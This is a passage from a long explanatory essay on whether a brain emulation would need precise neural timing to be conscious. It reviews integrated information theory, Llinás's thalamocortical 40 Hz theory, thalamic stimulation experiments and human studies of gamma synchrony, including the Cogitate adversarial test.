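Several findings support a window of roughly this length. According to Tononi, a fully formed sensory experience takes up to 100 to 200 ms to develop. Weak electrical stimulation of the cortical area for touch must continue for up to 500 ms before a person feels anything. In monkeys, many neurons in the primary visual cortex at first fire more when a figure appears, whether or not the animal reports seeing it, but after 80 to 100 ms their firing accurately predicts the report.

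These delays are expected if integration depends on signals travelling back and forth. Tononi imagines stimulating half of the brain in many different ways and watching the other half. After a tenth of a millisecond, no signal has reached the other half, so Φ is zero. After 100 ms, different stimuli have had time to produce different effects, but over much longer intervals these effects fade. Tononi therefore expects Φ to peak between tens and hundreds of milliseconds.

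A computer model of nine visual areas behaved similarly. Specialised neurons in different areas needed at least 80 ms to develop a specific, correlated pattern of firing. The pattern lasted for several hundred milliseconds, and after a second or more the network's activity was largely unrelated to the original disturbance.

The interactions within the window may still be fast. If a signal takes 10 ms to travel from one area to another, four round trips fit into 80 ms, and each volley has to make neurons fire at the other end. In the earlier example of a neuron with 100 inputs and a leaky membrane, 25 spikes had to arrive within about 2.3 ms to reach threshold. If the brain relies on such neurons, a process that takes 80 ms could depend on spikes arriving together within a period more than thirty times shorter.

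Tononi suggests that Φ may be higher if the elements of the system are minicolumns, which are narrow columns of heavily interconnected cortical neurons, rather than single neurons. His reason is that a minicolumn whose cells fire synchronously may have a significant effect on the rest of the brain, while scattered firing by single neurons may have less. On this view, the core might consist of columns in states that last tens of milliseconds, but part of each column's influence would depend on its neurons firing together.

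Tononi also mentions gain modulation as a candidate, in which one input changes how strongly a neuron responds to another. Like synchrony, it could let brain areas quickly alter how they affect one another, and it can work with firing rates alone.

### Whether a rate-based emulation could have a core

The formulas for the cluster index, neural complexity and Φ do not rule out a dynamic core in an emulation whose units carry firing rates and update once every 10 to 100 ms. All three apply to the states of a system's elements, and those states can be firing rates. The networks for which Tononi calculated Φ had no spikes, and their elements were continuous variables with random noise. Tononi also writes that if the elements are local groups of neurons, their firing patterns over tens to hundreds of milliseconds specify the experience.

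Later work on integrated information strengthened the case for a coarser timescale. In 2016 Erik Hoel, Tononi and colleagues calculated Φ for small simulated networks at different grains of space and time. In some of them, Φ was higher when the researchers treated several short time steps as one longer step. This can happen when the fine-grained behaviour is noisy or redundant, because the longer steps then have more definite causes and effects. If the brain is like this, a change in spike timing would not affect experience as long as the brain's coarser states and their effects stayed the same. The networks had only a handful of idealised elements, so they show that Φ can be highest at a coarse grain but don't establish the grain at which it is highest in the brain.

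The difficulty for a rate-based emulation is getting from one coarse state to the next. Suppose four neurons each fire exactly once in every 25 ms cycle, either early or late, and follow the a, b, a, b pattern. If an observer records which half of the cycle each spike falls in, the complexity is 2.33 bits. If the observer counts spikes once per cycle, every neuron's count is always 1, so the complexity is 0. A rate unit that averages over the whole cycle likewise loses all the information the neurons were exchanging. But if the neurons express a and b by firing fast or slowly for 100 ms at a time, rate units can keep all 2.33 bits. We can't tell from the mathematics which of these the brain does.

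Timing errors could also damage the core of a spiking emulation. If each of the four neurons independently fires in the wrong half of the cycle one time in ten, the complexity drops from 2.33 bits to 0.75 bits. A real brain would tolerate more errors, because its groups contain many neurons with similar roles and independent errors tend to average out. An incorrect delay on all the fibres between two areas would not average out, because every spike would arrive at the wrong time.

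The updating interval also matters. At 10 ms, eight steps fit into the 80 ms that the model of nine visual areas needed. A 40 Hz rhythm gets two and a half steps per cycle, which is barely enough to represent it, and anything above 50 Hz is lost. At 100 ms, if each unit responds to the others' previous states, a signal takes one step to reach another area and one to return. This 200 ms round trip leaves time for one or two exchanges in the period when a core should form and operate. These limits apply to how often the units influence one another, so an emulation that computes in fine steps can still save its firing rates only every 100 ms.

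A rate-based emulation that updates every 10 ms could probably have a dynamic core, provided its designers found rules that gave each group of neurons the right influence on the others. It is doubtful that one updating every 100 ms could. It is less clear whether the faster emulation would have the same core as the original brain. If synchrony helps determine which groups join the core, an emulation with no substitute for synchrony would recruit different groups and, on this theory, have different experiences.

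One way to test the rate-based emulation would be to stimulate the same group of neurons in it and in a detailed spiking model of the same tissue. If the effects reached different groups over the next few hundred milliseconds, the rate units would have left out something the core depends on, even if average activity matched in the two models.

### Conscious artefacts

Both Edelman and Tononi came to think that people could build a conscious machine, but they disagreed about what it would need. *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (Krichmar, 2021) describes a 2006 meeting at which Edelman, who had previously shown no interest in building such a machine, announced that it was time to do so. Krichmar, who was a research fellow at the institute, worked from an old page of notes and warns that memory is unreliable.

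Edelman listed ten steps, beginning with a reentrant architecture and a thalamocortical system. The rest included value systems that mark what matters to the machine, a body with a sense of its own position, motor control, language, and a "kindergarten" for learning from experience. Edelman thought almost any sensors would do as long as the machine had touch. The notes also mention computing power and a minimum number of neurons, but they give no figure for timing precision. The institute's researchers were then building detailed models of the thalamus and cortex that produced brain rhythms, among them a large spiking model by Izhikevich and Edelman. In Krichmar's judgement, nobody had adequately achieved any of the ten steps by 2021. Edelman himself had been optimistic, writing with Gally and Baars in *Biology of Consciousness* (2011) that there was enough evidence to consider designing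 and building a conscious artefact.

Tononi's 2004 theory requires less. It implies that any physical system with high Φ is conscious, whatever it is made of, and that a designer could shape the quality of its experience by arranging how its elements affect one another. A body, a sense of self and language help such a system to develop but are not necessary once it exists. Tononi points to dreaming, in which people remain conscious although very little passes between brain and body. An emulation without a body could therefore be conscious on Tononi's theory, though it would lack several of the steps on Edelman's list.

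But the same paper contains a thought experiment showing that, on this theory, even exact spike timing is not sufficient for consciousness. Electrodes make every neuron in a brain fire exactly as it does in yours, while something blocks all the synapses. Tononi holds that this brain would be unconscious because none of its neurons affects any other. A computer that merely replayed a recording of someone's spikes would, on this theory, be unconscious for the same reason.

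By 2015 Tononi and Christof Koch, Crick's former collaborator, were using integrated information theory to object to emulation on conventional computers. As mentioned earlier, they argued that such machines have too little of the right causal structure. They apply the theory to the machine's physical parts, such as transistors and wires, not to the neurons that the program describes. Two emulated neurons may strongly excite each other in the program, but no two pieces of hardware affect each other in the same way, because the processors fetch numbers from memory, update them and write them back. The objection might not apply to hardware whose physical units acted on one another as neurons do, and there the timing of the physical interactions would matter.

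This conclusion does not follow from the 1998 hypothesis. Its two measures are statistical and apply as readily to a program's variables as to neurons. Someone who accepts the dynamic core hypothesis but not the later theory can still ask whether the emulated neurons form a dynamic core, so on that view the precision of their interactions in simulated time still matters.

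## What thalamocortical oscillation theories require

The dynamic core hypothesis requires constant signaling between the thalamus and the cortex but doesn't specify its rhythm. The neurophysiologist Rodolfo Llinás proposed a rhythm of about 40 Hz. In his theory, a conscious moment arises when two kinds of signal from the thalamus reach the same cortical neurons within a single 40 Hz cycle.

### The two loops

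Nearly every area of the cortex receives fibres from the thalamus and sends fibres back, so activity can circulate between the two structures. The fibres from cortex to thalamus are about ten times as numerous as those running the other way, according to *Compensating for thalamocortical synaptic loss in Alzheimer's disease*, which models the network.

Llinás distinguishes two sets of loops between the thalamus and the cortex. One set runs through the specific nuclei of the thalamus, each of which handles one kind of information. For example, one nucleus relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, mostly to its middle layers. The other set runs through the nonspecific nuclei, chiefly the intralaminar nuclei, which connect to wide areas of the cortex, including its outermost layer. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness*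 describes the central thalamus, which includes the intralaminar nuclei, as an intermediary between the brain's arousal systems and the cortex. In Llinás's account, the specific loops supply the content of experience, such as the sight of a dog and the sound of its bark, and the nonspecific loops supply the context that joins them into one scene.

The two inputs meet on large pyramidal cells whose bodies lie in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex. Each cell has a long receiving branch, or dendrite, that extends to the surface. Specific input arrives on the lower part of the cell and nonspecific input near the top. Either one alone has a limited effect, but if they arrive together, the cell fires strongly and sends signals back to the thalamus, which helps sustain the next cycle.

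The two loops have to be phase-locked to each other, because running both at roughly 40 Hz would not be enough. Suppose the specific input arrives at 40 Hz and the nonspecific input at 41 Hz, and the cell responds only if they arrive within 5 ms of each other. The two rhythms would drift through every possible offset once a second, so the inputs would arrive close enough together only about 40% of the time.

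In 2002 Llinás, Elena Leznik and Francisco Urbano tested whether the inputs combine in this way. They stained slices of mouse brain with a voltage-sensitive dye, then stimulated a specific nucleus, an intralaminar nucleus, or both. Stimulating both produced a larger response in layer 5 than the sum of the separate responses, including when the pulses came at about 40 Hz. This is good evidence that cortical cells can detect when the two inputs coincide, but an experiment on brain slices can't show that consciousness depends on it.

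Later work complicates the division of labour. *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers* reports that fibres from a specific sensory nucleus also end densely on the upper dendrite, in the zone that produces calcium spikes, which are slower electrical events that can make the cell fire a burst. An emulation that sent specific input only to the middle layers would therefore get both the wiring and the timing wrong.

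### The magnetic recordings of 1993

The best-known human evidence for the theory comes from Llinás and Urs Ribary, who in 1993 used MEG to record from five healthy adults while they were awake, in deep sleep and in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. Coherent 40 Hz activity was strong in waking and REM sleep and much weaker in deep sleep. It also reached the front and back of the head at times up to 12 or 13 ms apart.

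Llinás and Ribary also played sounds and averaged many recordings, each lined up with the start of the sound. Averaging nearly cancels a rhythm unaffected by the sound, because the rhythm is at a different point in its cycle each time, but it preserves a rhythm that restarts with the sound. The 40 Hz rhythm remained in the average during waking but not during either kind of sleep. They concluded that dreaming resembles waking, except that the senses no longer affect the rhythm.

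If they are right, an emulation could have experiences without this resetting, as a dreamer does, but would need it to perceive the world normally. An engineer could test for resetting by playing clicks to the emulation and averaging its gamma activity.

The recordings support the rest of the theory less strongly. MEG responds mainly to the cortex, so they do not show that the thalamus took part. The 40 Hz signal that remained after averaging could also have been a short response added by each sound, rather than an existing rhythm that the sound reset. Dreaming is also less similar to waking than the 1993 recordings suggested. *Human Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Shows Local Increases in Low-Frequency Oscillations* (Baird, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2018) found that high-frequency activity was lower across the brain in REM sleep than in restful waking.

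Llinás later offered evidence from animals, writing in *Intrinsic electrical properties of mammalian neurons and CNS function* that deleting one type of calcium channel abolishes the 40 Hz rhythm and, with it, all cognitive function. But calcium channels of this type also trigger transmitter release at many synapses, so deleting them disrupts much more than the rhythm.

### Stimulating the thalamus

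Stimulation is a more direct test, because the experimenter changes the thalamus and observes the effects. Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, kept two macaques under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours. They then passed current through 16 electrode contacts in and around the central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar nuclei, usually for a minute at a time. They gave a score from 0 to 2 for each of five signs of arousal, including eye opening, limb movements and changes in heart rate.

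During successful stimulation, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked and reached with their arms while the anaesthetic was still flowing. Of 226 stimulations at 50 Hz, 55 raised the total score to 3 or more out of 10, with an average of 4.7. Stimulation worked better the closer the electrodes were to the centre of the nucleus. At the sites where it worked, 50 Hz reliably roused the animals, but 2, 10 and 200 Hz did not.

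The failure at 200 Hz shows that more pulses don't always produce more arousal, but the cortex may still not need a 50 Hz rhythm. Thalamic neurons may be unable to follow 200 pulses a second, or their synapses may weaken at that rate. Redinbaugh and colleagues suggest that 50 Hz may work partly because it mimics the normal firing rate of some cells in the nucleus, which fire 40 to 50 times a second during wakefulness.

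The cortical recordings also don't settle the matter, because either the extra spikes or the restored coordination could have roused the animals. Effective stimulation raised firing rates in the deep layers of a parietal area. It also raised coherence, a measure of how consistently two signals keep the same phase relationship, at several frequencies. Between the parietal and frontal areas, coherence rose in the gamma band and in the alpha band (8 to 15 Hz).

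Experiments on rats make a special role for 40 or 50 Hz less likely. In *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus*, researchers used light to stimulate the central thalamus of sleeping rats. Four of seven rats woke and moved around with apparent purpose at 40 Hz, as did four of six at 100 Hz. At 10 Hz, four of seven froze as if in an absence seizure, a brief lapse of awareness, and then went back to sleep. Redinbaugh and colleagues note that stimulation at 100 to 200 Hz also changed arousal in earlier studies of people, monkeys and rodents, which used larger or differently arranged electrodes.

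The choice of nucleus is also unsettled. Redinbaugh and colleagues found the neighbouring centromedian nucleus less effective than the central lateral. But *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* describes an experiment by Tasserie and colleagues in which stimulating mainly the centromedian nucleus restored signs of arousal and awareness in macaques under propofol. Anyone who kept only one intralaminar nucleus in an emulation would have to assume which one matters.

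Together, the stimulation studies support a requirement for strong thalamic drive, at roughly 40 pulses a second or more, to the right nuclei. They also show that slow rhythmic drive can be harmful. They don't show that the pulses must arrive at a particular point in a cortical cycle. Delivering 50 pulses a second at irregular intervals could test this. If the monkeys woke just as readily, the effect would depend on the pulse rate rather than the rhythm.

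### Recordings from the human thalamus

The theory has to explain more than arousal, since a waking person sees some things and misses others. In 2025 Zepeng Fang and colleagues published recordings from five patients who had electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex because of chronic headaches. Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* gives the main results. The patients looked for a visual stimulus that they sometimes saw and sometimes missed. They made matching eye movements in both cases, which helped separate perception from reporting it.

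The preprint *Human intralaminar and medial thalamic nuclei transiently gate conscious perception* reports that when patients saw the stimulus, the intralaminar and medial nuclei responded earlier and more strongly than the prefrontal cortex or the ventral nuclei of the thalamus. The thalamus and prefrontal cortex also synchronised briefly, but the rhythm organising this synchrony was 2 to 8 Hz, far below Llinás's 40 Hz. The phase of the slow thalamic rhythm regulated the strength of prefrontal activity.

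A slow rhythm tolerates much larger timing errors. At 8 Hz a cycle lasts 125 ms, so a 5 ms error is 4% of a cycle, compared with 20% at 40 Hz. However, Fang and colleagues studied only five patients and recorded the slow rhythm without altering it. The thalamus might have prepared the cortex to perceive rather than contributed to the perception itself. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex*, by Griffiths, Zaehle and colleagues, reports that such interactions preceded visual perception in six other patients, which fits a preparatory role.

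The two frequency ranges may also work together. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reviews recordings from people, mice and rats in which gamma activity in either the cortex or the thalamus carried information about activity at about 1 to 13 Hz in the other. Propofol reduced this exchange. On this evidence, an emulation would need to preserve the phase of the slow activity and its control over the amount of gamma activity, but might not need to match gamma phase between the two structures.

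*Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025) reports that aiming ultrasound at the lower front part of the thalamus, without surgery, made healthy people better at recognising faint objects. Across thalamic regions, the size of the improvement was related to the mix of core and matrix cells. Matrix cells project widely to the upper layers of the cortex, much as Llinás's nonspecific system does. The result supports a causal role for that system in perception, but it reveals little about spike timing because the ultrasound changed the activity of a whole region.

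### Delays and coincidence windows

If Llinás is right about 40 Hz, an emulation must deliver the specific and nonspecific inputs to each layer 5 cell within a short window. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann measured a related window in 1999. They found that a spike travelling from the cell body up the dendrite made a calcium spike easier to trigger if input reached the upper dendrite within several milliseconds of it. Input from the thalamus may extend the window. *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling* reports that thalamic fibres slightly excite the calcium zone before the cell's first spike, so input to the upper dendrite can contribute whether it arrives before or after that spike.

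A tolerance of a few milliseconds is therefore reasonable for the relative arrival of the two inputs. Distant areas don't all have to fire at once. Llinás and Ribary recorded a shift of 12 or 13 ms between the front and back of the head, which is about half a cycle at 40 Hz. An emulation that synchronized the whole cortex would remove this shift.

Conduction delays determine whether the inputs arrive together. The Alzheimer's model uses 1 ms for signals from the thalamus to the cortex and 5 ms for the return. The round trip takes 6 ms of a 25 ms cycle, leaving 19 ms for neurons to respond. If a programmer mistakenly set the return delay to 10 ms, every signal from the cortex would reach the thalamus a fifth of a cycle late.

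An engineer cannot calculate these delays from fibre length alone. Myelin, the fatty sheath around many fibres, speeds conduction 10 to 100 times, and *Layer 5 myelination gates corticothalamic coincidence detection* reviews evidence that its pattern varies so that spikes travelling different distances arrive together. Suppose two fibres run 3 mm and 6 mm from the thalamus to the edge of the cortex, and each then runs 0.6 mm inside it. If signals travel at 3 m/s outside the cortex and 0.3 m/s inside, the total delays are 3 ms and 4 ms. Using the slower speed throughout would give delays of 12 ms and 22 ms, increasing the difference from 1 ms to 10 ms. The brain scan would therefore have to record myelin, or the engineer would have to measure the delays in some other way.

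Wrong delays might also change the frequency of a rhythm. *Lifespan development of EEG alpha and aperiodic component sources* estimated conduction delays in 1,965 people and found that those with longer delays had slower alpha rhythms. The estimates came from fitting a model to EEG recordings, so they are less convincing than direct measurements of the fibres would be.

If the thalamus only has to provide strong drive, an emulation could be much less exact. It would need the right average firing rates in the intralaminar nuclei, and timing errors of several milliseconds would matter only if they changed how strongly the cortex responded.

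### Whether an emulation could omit the thalamus

The cortex can produce some of the relevant timing itself. In *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input* (2021), Lewis, Ni and colleagues used light to excite pyramidal neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Constant light produced strong gamma synchrony, so the rhythm did not have to be present in the input, though the thalamus was still connected and may have helped.

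Experiments on slices of mouse brain point to the same conclusion. In *UP States Protect Ongoing Cortical Activity from Thalamic Inputs*, Watson, MacLean and Yuste (2008) stimulated thalamic fibres while the cortex was in an UP state, a period when its neurons are close to firing. The stimulation did not change the timing patterns of the active neurons. When the cortex was quiet, the same stimulation started a new UP state. In these slices, the thalamus could start cortical activity but had little control over its details. It may have more influence in a waking brain, since an isolated slice is a poor guide to one.

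Havlík, Kozáková and Horáček (2017), in *Why and How. The Future of the Central Questions of Consciousness*, point to the images and sounds people experience while falling asleep, when the thalamus becomes less active but the cortex remains in a complex state. These experiences suggest that consciousness can continue with less thalamic drive, but not that it can continue without the thalamus.

An emulation that replaced the thalamus with a fixed 40 Hz clock would probably fail on Llinás's theory. The clock would not reset when a sound arrived, and it would send the same signal everywhere, whatever the cortex was doing. A better substitute would receive the cortex's output and return different signals to different areas, each within the correct window of a few milliseconds. It could work, because the coincidence mechanism doesn't require those signals to come from emulated thalamic cells,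 but it would have to do nearly everything the thalamus does. Replacing the thalamus would also save little computation, because it has far fewer neurons than the cortex.

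## Checking whether gamma synchrony tracks conscious perception

If gamma synchrony is part of consciousness or helps to cause it, it should change when a person's experience changes. Keeping the images the same while the experience changes is a better test than comparing the brain's responses to a picture and a blank screen, which differ in much more than what the person experiences. Binocular rivalry experiments do this by showing each eye a different picture. People see one picture for a short time and then the other, rather than a blend.

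Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues (1997), in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*, used rivalry to study awake cats that had squinted from an early age. Such cats see with one eye at a time and suppress the other. Their eyes automatically followed moving stripes, so their eye movements revealed which pattern they were seeing. When only one eye had a pattern in view, neurons in V1 fired in synchrony in the gamma range. When a second pattern appeared in the other eye, neurons responding to the pattern that the cat still saw became more synchronised, and those responding to the suppressed pattern became less so. Firing rates did not change in either group.

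This is probably the best single result in favour of gamma synchrony, because it comes from spikes, and their timing changed while their rates stayed the same. But it may not apply to animals with normal eyes. Few neurons in the cortex of a squinting cat respond to both eyes, so the competition between the eyes may work differently in these cats. *Perception-related modulations of local field potential power and coherence* (2004) reports a similar experiment on a monkey that pushed a lever to indicate which of two gratings it saw. Gamma activity in V1 did not depend on which grating the monkey saw, though power and coherence below 30 Hz did.

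### Power and phase locking

Human studies usually rely on EEG, MEG or electrodes that pool the activity of many cells, so they can't count coincident spikes. Most report power or phase locking instead.

Power is the square of a rhythm's amplitude at one place. Gamma activity can grow without any increase in synchrony, although some papers call gamma power "local synchronisation".

Phase locking compares two places. On each trial, the researcher works out how far each signal has got through its cycle and takes the difference. If the difference is similar on every trial, the two places are phase-locked, whether their signals are strong or weak. Pairwise phase consistency (PPC) turns this into a number:

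PPC = [2 / N(N − 1)] × Σ cos(θⱼ − θₖ), summed over all pairs of trials j and k

N is the number of trials and θⱼ is the phase difference between the two places on trial j. PPC is 1 if the difference is always the same, and averages 0 if it is random. An older measure, the phase-locking value, treats each difference as an arrow of length 1 and takes the length of the average arrow. It runs from 0 to 1, but it is too high when there are few trials. With 20 trials and no phase locking, it averages about 0.2.

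Both measures equal 1 if one place always lags the other by the same amount, such as a quarter of a cycle (about 6 ms at 40 Hz), so the two places don't have to be active at the same moment. Both measures fall when the lag varies, and the same variation in milliseconds lowers them much more at high frequencies. If the lag varies from trial to trial with a normal distribution, the expected PPC is exp(−(2πfσ)²), where f is the frequency and σ is the standard deviation of the lag in seconds.

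| Standard deviation of the lag | PPC at 10 Hz | PPC at 40 Hz | PPC at 70 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 5 ms | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 10 ms | 0.67 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

An emulation that added 5 ms of scatter to the relative timing of two areas would keep most of their phase locking at 10 Hz but lose most of it at 40 Hz. Gamma locking is also harder to detect in a real brain, because gamma signals are weak and recording noise distorts phase estimates.

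Many papers also report "high gamma", which is power between roughly 70 and 150 Hz. It mainly reflects how much the nearby neurons are firing, rather than a rhythm. A rhythm repeats at a preferred interval, so it produces a peak at one frequency, such as 50 Hz. A single brief electrical event contains a little of every frequency, much as a click contains every pitch. When many cells fire at random times, these events raise power across the whole band. If the cells fire twice as often, still at random, power doubles at every frequency without any increase in synchrony. A rate-based emulation could therefore, in principle, reproduce the rise and fall of high gamma.

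### Human studies that support gamma synchrony

In 1999 Eugenio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded EEG while people looked at high-contrast pictures of faces that are easy to recognise upright and hard to recognise upside down. According to *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?*, distant electrodes became phase-locked at around 40 Hz about 200 ms after an upright face appeared. This didn't happen when the picture was upside down and people failed to recognise it. The phase locking then broke down, and a second episode occurred when people pressed the button.

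People who fail to recognise an upside-down face still see a pattern of black and white patches. The experiment therefore compared two conscious experiences, only one of which included a recognised object. This makes it a reasonable test of binding but a poor test of whether synchrony separates conscious from unconscious processing.

Melloni, Molina and colleagues tested that question more directly in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (2007). They showed 15 people a word for 33 ms, with a 67 ms mask of squares and diamonds before and after it. About half a second later, the participants saw another word and had to judge whether it was the same. The brightness of the masks determined whether they could see the first word. They were right 94.5% of the time when they could see it and 52.2% when they couldn't (guessing would give 50%).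 The brain still processed the invisible words. In a separate test, 20 people responded to a visible word 15 ms faster when the invisible word was from the same category.

Visible and invisible words raised gamma power by about the same amount. But visible words also increased phase locking at 50 to 57 Hz between electrodes over the back and front of the head and across the two hemispheres, from 80 to 130 ms after the word appeared. This was the earliest difference between the conditions. Later differences included a larger slow wave over the front of the head from 130 ms and a stronger theta rhythm while people held the word in memory. Melloni and colleagues proposed that the brief synchrony allows people to become conscious of a word and triggers these later processes. They left open whether the synchrony is the experience itself or only the start of it.

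The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The masks differed in brightness between the two conditions. Melloni and colleagues subtracted the response to the masks alone, but this removes the effect of brightness only if the responses to mask and word simply add together. The main result was only just significant (p = 0.044), so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The researchers also chose which times and frequencies to test by searching the data for differences between the conditions, which made a significant result more likely. The exact timing is uncertain too because each phase estimate used 128 ms of signal.

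The skull and scalp spread each electrical source over many electrodes, so a single source can make distant electrodes look synchronised. This is less of a problem in this experiment, because such false synchrony has no lag, whereas the lags here varied widely and phase locking was more common between distant electrodes than between close ones. *To Perceive or Not Perceive* (2013) uses a measure that ignores any synchrony without a lag, and still reports a rise in gamma synchrony in the few hundred milliseconds before people reported recognising a hidden object. However, such a measure would also miss the synchrony in the original cat experiments, which had no lag on average.

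Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Rhythms of Consciousness*, returned to binocular rivalry, this time in nine people, who pressed buttons to report which of two complex patterns they saw. Gamma power at 35 to 45 Hz rose 540 to 600 ms before each press and again 220 to 280 ms before it. The estimated sources included prefrontal and parietal areas both times. In the later burst, they also included a right temporal area that handles complex patterns and the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that pressed the buttons. Phase locking between many of these areas also increased.

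Doesburg and colleagues concluded that gamma synchrony assembles each new percept and that the theta rhythm, at 4 to 7 Hz, determines when a new percept can begin. On this account, an emulation would have to reproduce both rhythms and their relationship. But they used the quiet period between the two bursts as their baseline, so they were bound to find more gamma activity in the bursts. They also did not compare these periods with similar periods when the percept stayed the same. Bursts 320 ms apart would repeat about three times a second, which is slower than theta, although phase locking between areas did seem to recur at 4 to 6 Hz.

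Gamma synchrony is also associated with conscious perception of faint stimuli that people only sometimes notice. *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* (2018) reports that gamma synchrony between brain areas was stronger for detected stimuli and fell below its resting level for missed ones.

In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), Gaillard and colleagues compared responses to masked and visible words in patients who had electrodes in their brains. Visible words produced a highly significant increase in phase locking between 300 and 500 ms, but in the beta band, just below gamma. Beta power fell at the same time, so power and phase locking can move in opposite directions. High-gamma power rose without an increase in high-gamma phase locking. The researchers did not find the early gamma synchrony that Melloni and colleagues reported.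 This counts against that result because electrodes inside the skull pick up far less muscle activity than EEG and blur the signals less, though the analysis may have missed an effect between 50 and 57 Hz.

### Attention, eye movements and other explanations

People tend to attend to what they see, so gamma activity could reflect attention instead of awareness. Valentin Wyart and Catherine Tallon-Baudry separated the two in 2008 by directing people's attention to one side while showing them patterns so faint that they saw only some of them. Higher-frequency gamma activity varied with attention whether or not people saw the pattern, while mid-frequency gamma activity was stronger when they saw it. Attention explains some of the gamma findings, but probably not all. The activity that varied with awareness was in the visual cortex, so the experiment doesn't show whether distant areas synchronised.

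Eye movements are a more serious problem for scalp recordings. The eyes make tiny jumps even when people try to keep them still, and each jump begins with a brief electrical spike from the eye muscles. In 2008 Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues showed that these spikes can produce the burst of gamma power that EEG often picks up 200 to 300 ms after a picture appears. The number of jumps also varies with the type of picture. *A Spiking Neurocomputational Model of High-Frequency Oscillatory Brain Responses* lists many experiments in which pictures of real objects evoked more gamma activity than scrambled or unrecognisable ones. Spikes from the eye muscles could account for some of those differences.

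The synchrony for upright faces occurs at about 200 ms, near this suspect period, and a muscle signal that reaches many electrodes can also create phase locking. The effect in the masked-word experiment came earlier and without a difference in gamma power, so eye movements are less likely to explain it. Doesburg and colleagues argue that their method would have traced eye-muscle signals to the eyes, and that the brain areas they found match those in fMRI studies of rivalry. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because EEG signals can't be located precisely.

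Gamma activity might also come from what people do with an experience after having it. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* (Gallotto et al., 2017) distinguishes the prerequisites of an experience, the activity that underlies it, and its consequences, such as remembering or reporting it. Comparing brain activity for seen and unseen stimuli picks up all three. In 2014 Michael Pitts and colleagues separated the experience from its consequences with a shape that sometimes appeared in the background while people did another task. At first, many people didn't notice the shape. After questions about it had alerted them, they saw it but didn't need it for their task. Finally, they had to judge the shape itself. Gamma activity increased only in this last stage, although people had already seen the shape in the second. This is strong evidence that the gamma activity in many EEG experiments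 reflects doing something with a percept, though Pitts and colleagues measured gamma power and not phase locking between distant areas.

Gamma also depends on the type of picture. In 2015 Dora Hermes and colleagues described recordings from electrodes on the surface of the human visual cortex. Striped gratings produced a clear gamma rhythm, with a narrow peak in power, but visual noise and many natural images did not. This fits the finding in monkeys that small breaks in a stimulus greatly weaken gamma. People see all three kinds of image without difficulty, so a strong gamma rhythm in visual cortex is not necessary for seeing, and experiments that use only gratings will exaggerate its importance.

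Jaan Aru and colleagues, including Singer and Melloni, tested in 2012 whether gamma activity in higher visual areas follows awareness. Adding visual information to a degraded picture made people more likely to report seeing it, and so did showing them the picture beforehand. If gamma activity reflected experience, it should have risen in both cases, but it rose only with the added information. This rules out a simple link between awareness and gamma activity in one area. It doesn't contradict Singer and Melloni's own theory, which already required synchrony between distant areas.

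### The Cogitate test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by the Cogitate Consortium, Ferrante and colleagues, reports the largest test of long-distance synchrony so far. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what each possible result would mean. Its leaders included Melloni and Pitts, and researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

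Supporters of integrated information theory expected neurons that contribute to one experience to affect one another. They therefore predicted that V1 and its neighbour V2 would synchronise in the gamma band with areas that respond to faces or objects, for as long as a person saw the picture. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information across a wide network centred on the prefrontal cortex. The theory's supporters predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the face or object areas, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

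Of the 256 people in the experiment, 120 had fMRI, 102 had MEG, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. They viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and looked for a few targets. Everything was clearly visible, so the experiment tested whether the synchrony that each theory requires was present when people certainly had the experience, rather than comparing seeing with not seeing. The main analysis used pictures that were irrelevant to the task, which reduces the problem that Pitts and colleagues had identified.

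The researchers calculated PPC between areas for pictures shown for 1 and 1.5 seconds. To find synchrony specific to the content of experience, they compared trials showing an area's preferred category with trials showing another category, such as faces with objects for face areas.

The study found no sustained gamma synchrony between V1/V2 and the face or object areas. Electrodes inside the skull picked up extra phase locking, but only at 2 to 25 Hz, and it ended within 0.75 seconds even though the pictures stayed on longer. MEG gave a similar result. Most of this slow phase locking came from the evoked response, the wave of activity that follows the appearance of any picture at a regular delay. If two areas each respond at a fixed time after the picture appears, their phases will match from trial to trial even if neither affects the other.

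The strength of the negative result depends on the recording method. The researchers used Bayes factors, which here compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence. For MEG, all the factors for gamma synchrony were above 3 in favour of no difference. For the electrodes inside the skull, the factors for V1/V2 ranged from 1.15, which is almost no evidence either way, to 4.9.

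An additional analysis, which the researchers had not planned as a test, did find brief gamma-band connections. Object areas were connected with V1/V2, and both face and object areas were connected with the prefrontal cortex at about the time the workspace theory predicts. But this analysis measured whether the strength of the signals rose and fell together, not whether their phases matched. Two areas whose neurons became more active at the same time would appear connected even if their spikes were unsynchronised.

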